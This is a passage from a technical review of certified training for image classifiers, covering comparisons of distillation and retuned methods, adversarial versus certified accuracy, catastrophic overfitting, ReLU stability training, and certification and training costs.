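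Tuning and distillation can have similar effects on SABR. At 2/255, De Palma's hand-tuned SABR networks averaged 79.38% clean and 63.54% certified accuracy. Adding a teacher raised these to 81.22% and 64.33%. The search by Kaulen and colleagues found a network with 81.96% and 64.11% without a teacher. Distilled SABR is therefore clearly better than the hand-tuned version on both metrics, but compared with the retuned version, it has slightly higher certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy. The two improvements might add up, but neither group tested them together.

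On Tiny ImageNet, CC-Dist has 4.11 points more clean accuracy than retuned MTL-IBP but 3.06 points less certified accuracy. CC-Dist also does better on both measures than another retuned SABR network, with 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy. The SABR network in the table beats AD-CERT on both measures. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on this dataset, but they compared it with CTBench's MTL-IBP network, which has 27.73%. The retuned MTL-IBP network has almost three points more.

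At 8/255, SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its output can change, leads these four methods by much more than they differ from each other. Both papers list it at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, over five points more certified accuracy than CC-Dist at almost the same clean accuracy. SortNet is not an ordinary ReLU network, and both papers limit their claims at this radius to ReLU networks. At 2/255, SortNet is far behind, with 56.94% certified accuracy.

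### How far the comparison can be trusted

These figures come from three groups with different procedures:

| | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | Retuned methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | OVAL | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
| Time limit per image | 600 s | 400 s for branch and bound, 1,000 s overall | 1,000 s |
| Reported result | mean of six runs | single run | single run |
| Tuning | by hand, mostly with older settings | by hand, described as minimal | 300 trials per method and setting |

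The time limits probably matter least, since Kaulen and colleagues got the same fronts with much shorter limits, although this may not hold for distilled networks.

The other two differences favour the retuned methods. Their single-run figures depend more on chance than CC-Dist's six-run means, and their hyperparameter search was much wider. On CIFAR-10, De Palma took α and the L1 penalty for CC-Dist from the 2023 version of CC-IBP, so a full search might well find better distilled networks. All three groups tuned on the test images, but the group that tried the most settings had the most opportunity to benefit from this.

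There is therefore good evidence that a robust teacher improves CC-IBP under matched conditions, especially at small radii. The evidence that CC-Dist or AD-CERT beats a fully tuned SABR or MTL-IBP is much weaker, and on Tiny ImageNet AD-CERT does worse than one such network on both measures. A fairer test would be to run the same search for CC-IBP with and without a teacher and compare the two fronts under one complete verifier.

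## Training for robustness to attacks: what adversarial accuracy adds

Researchers usually tune certified training for certified accuracy and report adversarial accuracy only for reference. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) instead tuned it to produce networks that resist attacks, whether or not a verifier could prove their robustness. On CIFAR-10 at large radii, these networks matched or beat some networks from multi-step adversarial training but lost a lot of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, they did worse than networks from multi-step training.

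### How the attack affects the measurement

Adversarial accuracy can overstate true robust accuracy more when the attack is weaker. The number in a name like PGD-10 is usually the number of attack steps. AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines multi-step gradient attacks with a random search. CTBench instead uses PGD and a branch-and-bound search for networks from certified training.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a weak attack can overstate robustness. Pan trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and tested it throughout training. As the network lost its robustness, its accuracy under a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255 rose, at one stage reaching 86%, while PGD-10 reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from where the attack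 starts, which is less than the radius. The network had also developed gradient masking, meaning that the gradient near an image no longer led short attacks to the adversarial examples.

### Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

The network failed in this way because Pan trained it against a single-step attack. Multi-step PGD makes training slow, since every step needs another gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size instead:

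x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each pixel value up or down by ε, so the altered image lies at a corner of the permitted region. Training against FGSM can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists FGSM but suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks. In Pan's run, accuracy under PGD-10, a multi-step attack, fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (a single pass through the training images).

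Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone who monitored only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would have missed the failure.

One remedy, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε before the step. It needs no extra computation and often works at smaller radii, but can fail at larger ones. Other remedies adapt the step size during training, as *SORA* (2026) describes, or penalise networks that are far from linear around each image.

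### Adding interval bounds to single-step training

De Palma, Durand and colleagues expected interval bounds to help because networks trained with more attack steps had smaller IBP losses. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, the IBP loss was about 3,300,000 after N-FGSM training, 213,000 after PGD-5 and 26,000 after PGD-10. Multi-step training makes a network more nearly linear around each image, which tightens its bounds. They therefore tested whether tightening the bounds directly would make single-step training robust, using three methods:

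- MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.
- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses: (adversarial loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α.
- ForwAbs, a new method, adds a penalty on an estimate of how wide the output intervals are. It gets the estimate from one pass through the network with every weight made positive and the ReLUs removed. A ReLU can only narrow an interval, so the estimate is never below the IBP width.

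The difference between a sum and a product matters in deep networks because interval bounds grow enormously from layer to layer. Before training, PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network common in adversarial training, had an IBP loss of about 2 × 10¹⁶ at 24/255, compared with about 9 × 10⁵ for CNN7. With the α of 10⁻⁸ chosen for MTL-IBP, the IBP term would still start at 2 × 10⁸ and far exceed the adversarial loss. With the α of 0.02 chosen for Exp-IBP, the IBP loss contributes a factor of only (2 × 10¹⁶)^0.02 ≈ 2.1. MTL-IBP's α and radius had to be raised gradually from zero to make larger values of α usable.

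For most experiments, they set aside 20% of the training images, chose the settings with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on those images, and retrained on the full training set. This avoids tuning on test images, which is common in certified training.

### Where the failure disappears

With plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 lost nearly all its robustness midway through training at radius 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. Each of the three methods prevented this at both radii. This shows only that they can prevent it, because their settings for this experiment were tuned on the test images.

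They then used N-FGSM as the training attack and compared the methods with multi-step training. These are the AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 after 30 epochs, averaged over five runs:

| Network | Exp-IBP (%) | ForwAbs (%) | PGD-5 (%) | PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 13.67 | 12.92 | 12.39 | 15.83 |
| CNN7 | 14.50 | 14.98 | 13.29 | 16.03 |
| CNN5 | 15.26 | 14.36 | 12.94 | 15.28 |

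Exp-IBP has a higher average than PGD-5 on all three networks and matches PGD-10 on CNN5, the shallowest. It suits shallow networks because their interval bounds are already much tighter, so tightening them further does less harm.

The same approach can also do harm. On PreActResNet18, settings tuned for a radius of 24/255 greatly reduced AutoAttack accuracy at 12/255. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM worked at every radius tested, but adding MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255. The later experiments did not include MTL-IBP.

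### What robustness at large radii costs

A longer schedule of 160 epochs on CNN7 gave certified training its best results. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28 / 37.76 | 62.38 / 7.13 | 57.46 / 0.23 | 29.07 / 0.02 |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30 / 38.44 | 31.30 / 20.72 | 23.03 / 14.79 | 6.85 / 3.25 |
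| ForwAbs | 74.26 / 37.92 | 46.54 / 17.61 | 30.15 / 14.39 | 16.85 / 4.31 |
| IBP | 39.37 / 29.43 | 31.65 / 21.72 | 23.51 / 16.73 | 7.29 / 3.78 |
| PGD-5 | 79.81 / 37.32 | 64.07 / 18.19 | 49.31 / 11.47 | 28.53 / 5.52 |
| PGD-10 | 77.07 / 40.14 | 58.44 / 21.13 | 39.99 / 15.14 | 23.56 / 6.15 |

Exp-IBP has higher adversarial accuracy than PGD-5 in all three CIFAR-10 settings. Plain IBP, which uses no attack in training, beats even PGD-10 by 1.59 points at 24/255. It also leads by 0.59 points at 16/255, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On CIFAR-100, PGD-5 and PGD-10 both do better than all the certified training methods.

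IBP leads at 24/255, but its clean accuracy is 16.48 points lower than PGD-10's. The lead also matters less than it seems, because a network that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the same class would score 10% on clean, adversarial and certified accuracy. IBP is less than seven points above that, and PGD-5 less than two.

The result at 8/255 is more useful in practice. Exp-IBP keeps 76.30% clean accuracy there and beats PGD-5 by 1.12 points under attack, though it trails PGD-10 by 1.70. N-FGSM did not fail in this setting, so adding interval bounds gained only 0.68 points.

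Tuning for AutoAttack accuracy alone probably reduced clean accuracy more than necessary. At 20/255, De Palma, Durand and colleagues found weaker settings that reduced catastrophic overfitting on PreActResNet18 without much loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also compared the certified training methods with ELLE, a penalty designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the certified training methods matched or beat ELLE under AutoAttack at 20/255 and above, but on CIFAR-100 ELLE did much better at every radius.

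### Tuning for attacks or for proofs

The best α depends on whether the goal is adversarial or certified accuracy. At 8/255, the Exp-IBP networks trained with an α of 0.005 reach 38.44% AutoAttack accuracy. The earlier expressive-loss networks, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy with an α of about 0.5, reach at most 36.50%. The smaller α therefore gains about two points under attack. However, IBP cannot certify any of the resulting networks' predictions, though a complete verifier might certify some.

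Interval bounds had already prevented catastrophic overfitting in those earlier networks. At 8/255, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues had trained with a single-step attack. When De Palma, Durand and colleagues trained CNN7 against that attack without the IBP loss, its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.00%. At 2/255, training against the same attack without the IBP loss caused no such failure. It gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 74.46%, compared with 69.33% for the best expressive-loss network.

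### Certified training against PGD and EDAC

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues similarly found that networks tuned for certified accuracy sometimes beat PGD-trained networks under attack at large radii. On MNIST at radius 0.3, TAPS has 94.66% adversarial accuracy and PGD has 93.83%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, SABR has 36.11% and PGD has 35.93%, a difference of 18 images out of 10,000. EDAC, a stronger adversarial training method, beats both in each setting, with 95.02% on MNIST and 42.48% on CIFAR-10.

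SABR's small lead over PGD also depends on a weak baseline. With the same CNN7 design, De Palma, Durand and colleagues reached 40.14% with PGD-10 and 37.76% with single-step N-FGSM. They point out that CTBench used an L1 penalty for its adversarial training baselines, while they used weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that is more common in adversarial training. Larger networks do better still. Pan reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for an 18-layer network whose training also uses a single-step attack. Certified training is therefore not the best way to resist known attacks at 8/255.

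### What the certifiability gap separates

Adversarial accuracy helps explain why a network has no certificate for an image. The next table uses Mao and colleagues' accuracies to divide the CIFAR-10 test images by reason at 2/255. Each row adds up to 100%.

| Training method | Misclassified unmodified (%) | Broken by the attack (%) | Neither broken nor proved (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
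| IBP | 32.51 | 11.39 | 0.11 | 55.99 |
| TAPS | 25.56 | 11.82 | 1.35 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 22.14 | 12.30 | 1.95 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 21.18 | 11.13 | 3.28 | 64.41 |
| PGD | 11.33 | 16.26 | about 72 | about 0 |

The fourth column is the certifiability gap, which is adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy. For IBP, adversarial accuracy is 56.10% and certified accuracy is 55.99%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.11 points. IBP's certified accuracy is low because the network misclassifies many images and attacks succeed on others. For MTL-IBP, the two accuracies are 67.69% and 64.41%, so up to 3.28 points of its shortfall may come from images on which the network is robust but the verifier failed to prove it.

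Attacks succeed on about the same number of images for both networks, so most of MTL-IBP's lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. The PGD network has the highest adversarial accuracy of the five, but nearly all the images it still classifies correctly under attack are undecided.

At 8/255, the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is below 0.8 points for all six certified training methods in CTBench. More verification time could therefore add little to certified accuracy, and further gains would have to come mainly from better training. But a small gap doesn't by itself make a network good, since a network that always predicts the same class has no gap.

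### A robust teacher with few proofs

The same contrast appears in CC-Dist, where a certifiable student network learns from an adversarially trained teacher. De Palma compared one student with its teacher in each setting:

| Setting | Network | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified, first 500 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| | Student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
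| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| | Student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| | Student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |
| | Student | 28.17 | 17.87 | 5.6 |

At 2/255, the student's AutoAttack accuracy is 2.55 points lower than the teacher's and its clean accuracy is 6.68 points lower, but it gains proofs for more than 60% of the images. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is 23 points lower. The teacher is the better network in every row for someone who only needs resistance to known attacks.

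Subtracting the last two columns does not give the certifiability gap, because AutoAttack ran on the whole test set and the verifier ran on only 500 images. The verifier used fewer images because branch and bound takes so long on the teachers. On Tiny ImageNet, the student's certified accuracy is even higher than its AutoAttack accuracy, which would be impossible on the same images. On the full test set, this student has 27.88% certified accuracy, so its gap is 4.42 points. At 2/255, certified accuracy on the full test set is 64.60%, which gives a gap of 6.11 points.

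The teacher's 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet also shows that adversarial training can produce a fair number of provable predictions when the radius is small. The verifier proved none of the first 10 images for CTBench's PGD networks, but a network with a true rate of 17.4% would give that result about one time in seven.

### How far to trust adversarial accuracy

Low adversarial accuracy is conclusive evidence that a network is not robust, because every failure comes with an altered image that fools the network. Adversarial accuracy is also practical to compute for networks too large for a complete verifier. De Palma, Durand and colleagues say that robustness to strong attack suites is sufficient for many practical uses, but warn that an unseen attack might still succeed.

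*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of defences that resist only known attacks. An attacker needs only one method that works, so high adversarial accuracy does not guarantee that a model is robust.

This objection is more serious when the certifiability gap is larger. No future attack within 2/255 could lower the adversarial accuracy of CTBench's IBP network by more than 0.11 points, because the other images counted as robust are certified. The PGD network has almost no certified images, so its 72.41% adversarial accuracy is reliable only if AutoAttack found nearly all the adversarial examples. Reporting certified accuracy alongside adversarial accuracy shows how much of a network's apparent robustness depends on the attack.

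Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that the prediction stays the same near a given input, and the prediction may be wrong. Researchers can check the prediction against the label when they compute certified accuracy on a test set, but a deployed system has no label. An attacker could submit an image that the network already misclassifies, and the verifier could certify the wrong answer. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns which regions around an input contain no adversarial examples.

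The guarantee also covers only one kind of change. At 2/255, a certificate covers changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by two steps at once, but not changing a single value by three. It also doesn't normally cover rotating or shifting the image, or a backdoor planted during training. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" leads users to expect protection against all of these and to neglect other security measures. They acknowledge the view that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but think a false sense of security is likely.

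Adversarial accuracy at the same radius shares these limits, so they are no reason to prefer it. AutoAttack searches the same set of small changes and also misses rotations and backdoors. But attacks are easier to adapt than proofs. Testing a network on rotated images only requires a search over rotations, whereas a proof needs bounds that hold for every permitted angle.

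## ReLU stability training: unstable neurons and certification time

Proofs usually take far more computation than attacks, and how much more depends on the network. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) made networks easier to verify by training them to have few unstable neurons. Their verifier then solved MNIST cases 4 to 13 times as fast. Newer methods are more accurate, but the number of unstable neurons and the certification time are still useful measures of how hard a network is to verify. They are poor measures of how good the network is, since the method with the most unstable neurons has the highest certified accuracy in CTBench's results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

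### Why unstable neurons take time

A verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input of every ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged for every permitted image, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. The neuron is linear in both cases and adds no difficulty. If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier has to approximate the neuron or split on it.

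*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) explains that after a verifier splits an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases, it no longer needs to approximate that neuron in either case, so its bounds get tighter. Stable neurons never need a split, so the total number of neurons matters less than the number of unstable ones. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

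### The stability loss

Multiplying the signs of u and l gives 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one. Training cannot use this product directly, because it is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version, where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

stability loss for one neuron = −tanh(1 + u × l)

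Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 2. Then u × l = −2 and the loss is −tanh(−1) ≈ 0.76. If training shifts the range to between 0.5 and 3.5, the neuron becomes stable and the loss falls to −tanh(2.75) ≈ −0.99. Narrowing the range also lowers the loss, even if the neuron stays unstable. For a range from −0.1 to 0.2, the loss is about −0.75.

The total training loss was the PGD adversarial training loss plus a small weight times the sum of this loss over all the neurons. The bounds u and l came from interval arithmetic, either in the same form as IBP or in a tighter version that lets some terms cancel. Interval bounds are never too narrow, so the loss penalises every unstable neuron, but it also penalises some stable ones.

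### Weight sparsity

The verifier in these experiments turned each image into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear constraints with a yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron. A network with many zero weights gives a smaller program, so Xiao and colleagues used an L1 penalty and set all weights smaller than 0.001 to zero. They also removed any ReLU that was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, replacing it with zero, and any that was off for fewer than 10%, letting its input pass straight through.

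They added these steps one at a time on MNIST at 0.1:

| Training | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Unstable neurons per image | Solving time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 99.17 | 19.00 | 1,517.9 | 2,970 |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00 | 82.17 | 505.3 | 21.99 |
| + small weights set to zero | 98.99 | 89.13 | 502.7 | 11.71 |
| + little-used ReLUs removed | 98.94 | 91.58 | 278.2 | 6.43 |
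| + stability loss | 98.68 | 94.33 | 101.0 | 0.49 |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds.

The L1 penalty made the biggest difference, removing two-thirds of the unstable neurons even though it does not directly penalize instability. Setting small weights to zero hardly changed the number of unstable neurons but nearly halved the solving time, so sparsity itself speeds up solving. Adding the stability loss then made solving 13 times as fast and lowered clean accuracy by 0.26 points.

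### What the speedup cost

Xiao and colleagues used small networks with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 neurons. In the next table, the control networks have all the improvements above except the stability loss. Before solving a case, the verifier must build the program, which includes computing bounds for every neuron. The last column gives the solving time, followed by the building time.

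| Setting | Network | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) | Certified (%) | Unstable neurons | Solve / build (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Control | 97.75 | 91.64 | 77.99 | 160.9 | 11.80 / 5.14 |
| | Stability loss | 97.33 | 92.05 | 80.68 | 101.5 | 2.78 / 4.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Control | 64.64 | 51.58 | 45.53 | 360.0 | 21.75 / 66.42 |
| | Stability loss | 61.12 | 49.92 | 45.93 | 234.3 | 13.50 / 52.58 |
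| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Control | 50.69 | 31.28 | 7.09 | 665.9 | 82.91 / 73.28 |
| | Stability loss | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 | 54.2 | 22.33 / 38.84 |

The published speedups are based on solving time only. Including building time reduces the speedup on MNIST at 0.1 from 13 times to 2.9 times, because building a program took 9.61 seconds for the control network and 4.98 seconds for the network trained for ReLU stability. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the speedup falls from 1.6 times to 1.3 times.

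The stability loss raised certified accuracy in every setting. The gain was largest at 8/255, where certified accuracy nearly tripled, but clean accuracy fell by more than 10 points and accuracy under PGD fell by 4.5. The control network's true robust accuracy there lies between 7.09% and 31.28%, while the verifier's proofs and counterexamples place the network trained with the stability loss between 20.27% and 22.74%, so the control network may even be the more robust of the two. The stability loss did greatly reduce the uncertainty about robust accuracy, which is valuable to someone who needs proofs.

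Too much stability can also reduce certified accuracy. At 2/255, a version trained with the looser interval bounds had only 170.1 unstable neurons and took 6.30 seconds to solve. It certified 44.44% of images, fewer than the control network, and its clean accuracy was 57.83%. Xiao and colleagues warn that weighting the stability loss heavily reduces what a network can learn, and suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

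The number of unstable neurons does not determine the solving time. On MNIST, networks trained with the stability loss have almost the same number at radius 0.1 as at radius 0.3 (101.0 and 101.5), but solving took nearly six times as long at the larger radius.

### Later work on stability

Training on interval bounds soon gave better results. Xiao and colleagues list a network trained with an early form of IBP that reached 52.20% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a radius slightly below 2/255 and on 500 images, compared with 45.93% for their own. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that the stability loss had not improved certified training when other researchers tried it.

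Later work has also used this idea outside certified training. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that the original loss depends on bounds for one radius, so verification can still be slow at another. Their method uses no bounds. It searches for a nearby image whose neuron behavior differs as much as possible from the original's, then trains the network to make the two patterns more alike. They report verification speedups of up to 450% with accuracy preserved.

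A verifier can also exploit stability without changing the network. A neuron that is unstable over the whole permitted region may be stable in part of it, so each split can make other neurons stable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that detects such neurons during verification. This approach does not reduce accuracy, whereas training with a stability loss produces a different and often less accurate network.

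### Two ways to count unstable neurons

Finding the exact number of unstable neurons is hard, so researchers compute upper or lower bounds on it. Shi and colleagues count a neuron as unstable if its IBP bounds include zero. Loose bounds can include zero even when the neuron never switches between active and inactive, so this count is an upper bound on the true number.

Mao and colleagues instead sample 50 altered images within the radius, run the network on each and count the neurons that switch. The count is a lower bound, because some neurons may switch only on images they did not sample. They draw the pixel changes from a normal distribution and cut them off at the radius, which puts about a third of the values exactly at the edge. They chose this distribution because neurons are most likely to switch near the original image or at the edge.

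These are both estimates for CTBench's networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The undecided images make up the certifiability gap.

| Training method | Unstable, sampling (%) | Unstable, IBP bounds (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Undecided images | Certification time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 55.99 | 11 | 36 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 57.11 | 17 | 53 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 61.27 | 135 | 31 |
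| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 63.61 | 195 | 44 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 64.21 | 188 | 83 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 64.41 | 328 | 75 |

The two estimates are close for IBP training, where the true share of unstable neurons is between 0.97% and 1.26%. For MTL-IBP, it is between 1.53% and 3.42%. MTL-IBP therefore has 1.6 times as many unstable neurons as IBP when estimated by sampling, but 2.7 times as many when estimated with IBP bounds. The six methods rank in the same order under both estimates.

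All these percentages are small, but CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, so even 1% is about 2,300 unstable neurons, far more than in any of the small networks that Xiao and colleagues found hard to verify in 2018. Better verifiers and graphics processors have made such numbers manageable, mainly because a verifier rarely has to split on every unstable neuron.

MTL-IBP has the most unstable neurons and the highest certified accuracy, while IBP has the fewest and the lowest. Within this group, certified accuracy rises with the number of unstable neurons, probably because weaker regularisation lets the network fit the data better and a complete verifier can still handle the unstable neurons that remain. This does not hold for PGD adversarial training, which leaves too many unstable neurons for a complete verifier to handle. A useless network can also have a low count. If every ReLU is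 always off, the network has no unstable neurons and gives every image the same class.

The number of unstable neurons is only a rough guide to certification time. The SABR network has more unstable neurons than the STAPS network by both estimates, but it took about half as long to certify.

### Measured certification times

Kaulen and colleagues report the average time per test image for the networks on each method's final front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

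| Setting | IBP (s) | CROWN-IBP (s) | SABR (s) | MTL-IBP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.39 | 27.11 | 52.03 | 47.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.69 | 9.10 | 15.54 | 11.73 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 16.32 | 15.12 | 45.68 | 37.43 |

In this table, MTL-IBP networks take 6.4 times as long to verify as IBP networks at 2/255. In CTBench the ratio is about two, with roughly 27 seconds per image for MTL-IBP and 13 for IBP. At 8/255, MTL-IBP is faster than IBP in this table, but in CTBench the MTL-IBP network took 16 hours and the IBP network took 5.

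Certification time therefore depends on a network's point on the trade-off curve as well as on the training method. Kaulen and colleagues' IBP front at 8/255 includes networks trained with a lot of weight on the clean loss, which are probably harder to verify than CTBench's IBP network. Their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 were trained with less weight on the IBP loss than CTBench's, which would explain why they take longer to certify even on a faster graphics processor.

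Certification times from different papers are hard to compare because the hardware and verifiers differ. Mao and colleagues used an NVIDIA L4 at 2/255 and an older RTX 2080 Ti at 8/255, while Kaulen and colleagues used H100s. CTBench used MN-BaB as its verifier, and the 2026 study used α,β-CROWN. Hardware can also affect certified accuracy, because a faster processor finishes more cases before the time limit.

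Averaging certification time over the whole test set also makes networks that misclassify many images look faster to verify. A misclassified image needs no proof, so a verifier can skip it in almost no time. If the verifier skipped all such images at 2/255, the averages per correctly classified image would be about 59 seconds for MTL-IBP and 10 for IBP, assuming typical clean accuracies of 80% and 72%. The ratio between the methods would fall slightly, from 6.4 to just under 6.

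### How much time goes on images that reach the limit

In CTBench, the IBP network has 11 undecided images, which at 1,000 seconds each would take only about 3 of its 36 hours. The same calculation for MTL-IBP gives 91 hours, more than the 75 reported for the whole test set, and it also gives impossible results for TAPS and SABR. Either the verifier must have stopped early on some images or the reported times leave something out, so these figures don't give a reliable estimate of the share of MTL-IBP's time spent on undecided images.

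An experiment by Kaulen and colleagues allows a better estimate. They compared limits of 1,000 and 100 seconds for the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, each with 10,000 test images. The total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, or from 47.2 to 7.5 seconds per image. Only images that had run for more than 100 seconds could contribute to this saving of 39.7 seconds, and each could save at most 900 seconds. Their share is therefore:

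at least 39.7 / 900 ≈ 4.4%, and at most 7.5 / 100 = 7.5%

The upper figure holds because each of these images still uses 100 seconds under the shorter limit. Even if the share is only 4.4%, these images account for 39.7 + 4.4 = 44.1 of the 47.2 seconds, or 93% of the total time. The 47-second average is therefore misleading about a typical image, since about one image in 20 takes minutes and the rest average around three seconds or less.

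### Certified accuracy at different levels of effort

Most of the certification time may go on a few images, but MTL-IBP networks also need branch and bound for most of their proofs. Mao and colleagues used branch and bound only where the fast verifiers failed, so their results at 2/255 show how much each step added:

| | IBP training | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by IBP bounds | 54.22% | 0.62% |
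| Certified by CROWN-IBP bounds | 54.57% | 23.31% |
| Certified by branch and bound | 55.99% | 64.41% |
| Correctly classified images left for branch and bound | 1,292 | 5,551 |
| Additional proofs from branch and bound | 142 | 4,110 |
| Total certification time per additional proof | 15 minutes | 1 minute |

IBP's bounds alone give 97% of the proofs for the IBP-trained network, while branch and bound gives 64% of those for MTL-IBP.

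The IBP-trained network leads by more than 30 points under CROWN-IBP's bounds. Tighter fast bounds reduce that lead but may not remove it. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks from published settings, the IBP network reached 53.21% with CROWN and the MTL-IBP network reached 50.09%.

The IBP-trained network takes less time to verify in total because few of its images need branch and bound, even though each one takes longer. If the fast verifiers take negligible time, branch and bound took about 100 seconds per image for the IBP-trained network and 49 seconds for MTL-IBP. An attack can break most of the images left for the IBP-trained network, so extra computation produces few proofs. For MTL-IBP, nearly three-quarters of the remaining images are provably robust.

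### Cutting the time limit

With a time limit of 100 seconds, Kaulen and colleagues recovered most of the networks on the CIFAR-10 fronts found with 1,000 seconds. For SABR at 2/255, verification time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. They describe the savings as more than tenfold, but by their own figures the reduction was 6.3 times for MTL-IBP and 7.0 times for SABR. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved verification time, from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR.

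Longer time limits moved the fronts towards higher certified accuracy but mostly preserved their shape, so a short limit is enough to choose which networks to keep. Kaulen and colleagues still recommend a long limit for final results because it gives the highest certified accuracy. A long limit also matters when two methods are nearly tied, as SABR and MTL-IBP are at 2/255, because a few images that need more than 100 seconds could change which method ranks higher.

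### Whether networks should be cheap to verify

Kaulen and colleagues want the field to aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of repeatedly raising time limits to certify a few more images. Their main reason is that compute-intensive verification could restrict research to groups with large computing resources.

The main argument against this goal is that a developer certifies a network only once, before using it, and the time this takes doesn't affect the speed of ordinary predictions. In CTBench, certification on one graphics processor took 39 hours longer for MTL-IBP than for IBP, which is little time for a network that will be used for years. The MTL-IBP network has proofs for 842 more test images and classifies 1,133 more correctly.

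This argument is strong for a single finished network but weaker during development, when researchers may verify dozens of candidates and have to start again whenever they retrain. It also depends on the user needing only certified accuracy on test images. That figure estimates how often the network is provably robust, but it does not prove robustness on new images. A system that needs such a proof has to run verification on each new image, and a wait of up to 1,000 seconds would rule out most real-time uses. For such a system, certified accuracy under fast bounds is more relevant, and at 2/255 the IBP-trained network would be the better choice despite its lower clean accuracy.

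## Training cost: operation counts, measured hours and equal budgets

Whether training or certification takes more computation depends on the dataset. In CTBench, MTL-IBP needed 10 hours of training and 75 hours of certification on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 42 hours of training and 1.4 hours of certification on Tiny ImageNet. Researchers compare the computation needed for training by counting operations, timing runs, or giving every method the same number of training hours and comparing the resulting accuracies. Estimates from counts and timings can differ by a factor of six. When every method gets the same number of hours, the best method can depend on that number.

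### Counting in training steps

Let T be the cost of one ordinary training step, which is a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradients. Mao and colleagues express the cost per batch of each method in this unit:

| Method | Cost per batch | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | (M + 1)T | attack, then an ordinary step |
| IBP | 2T | lower and upper bounds |
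| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | IBP bounds, then linear bounds on the output |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | attack and IBP |
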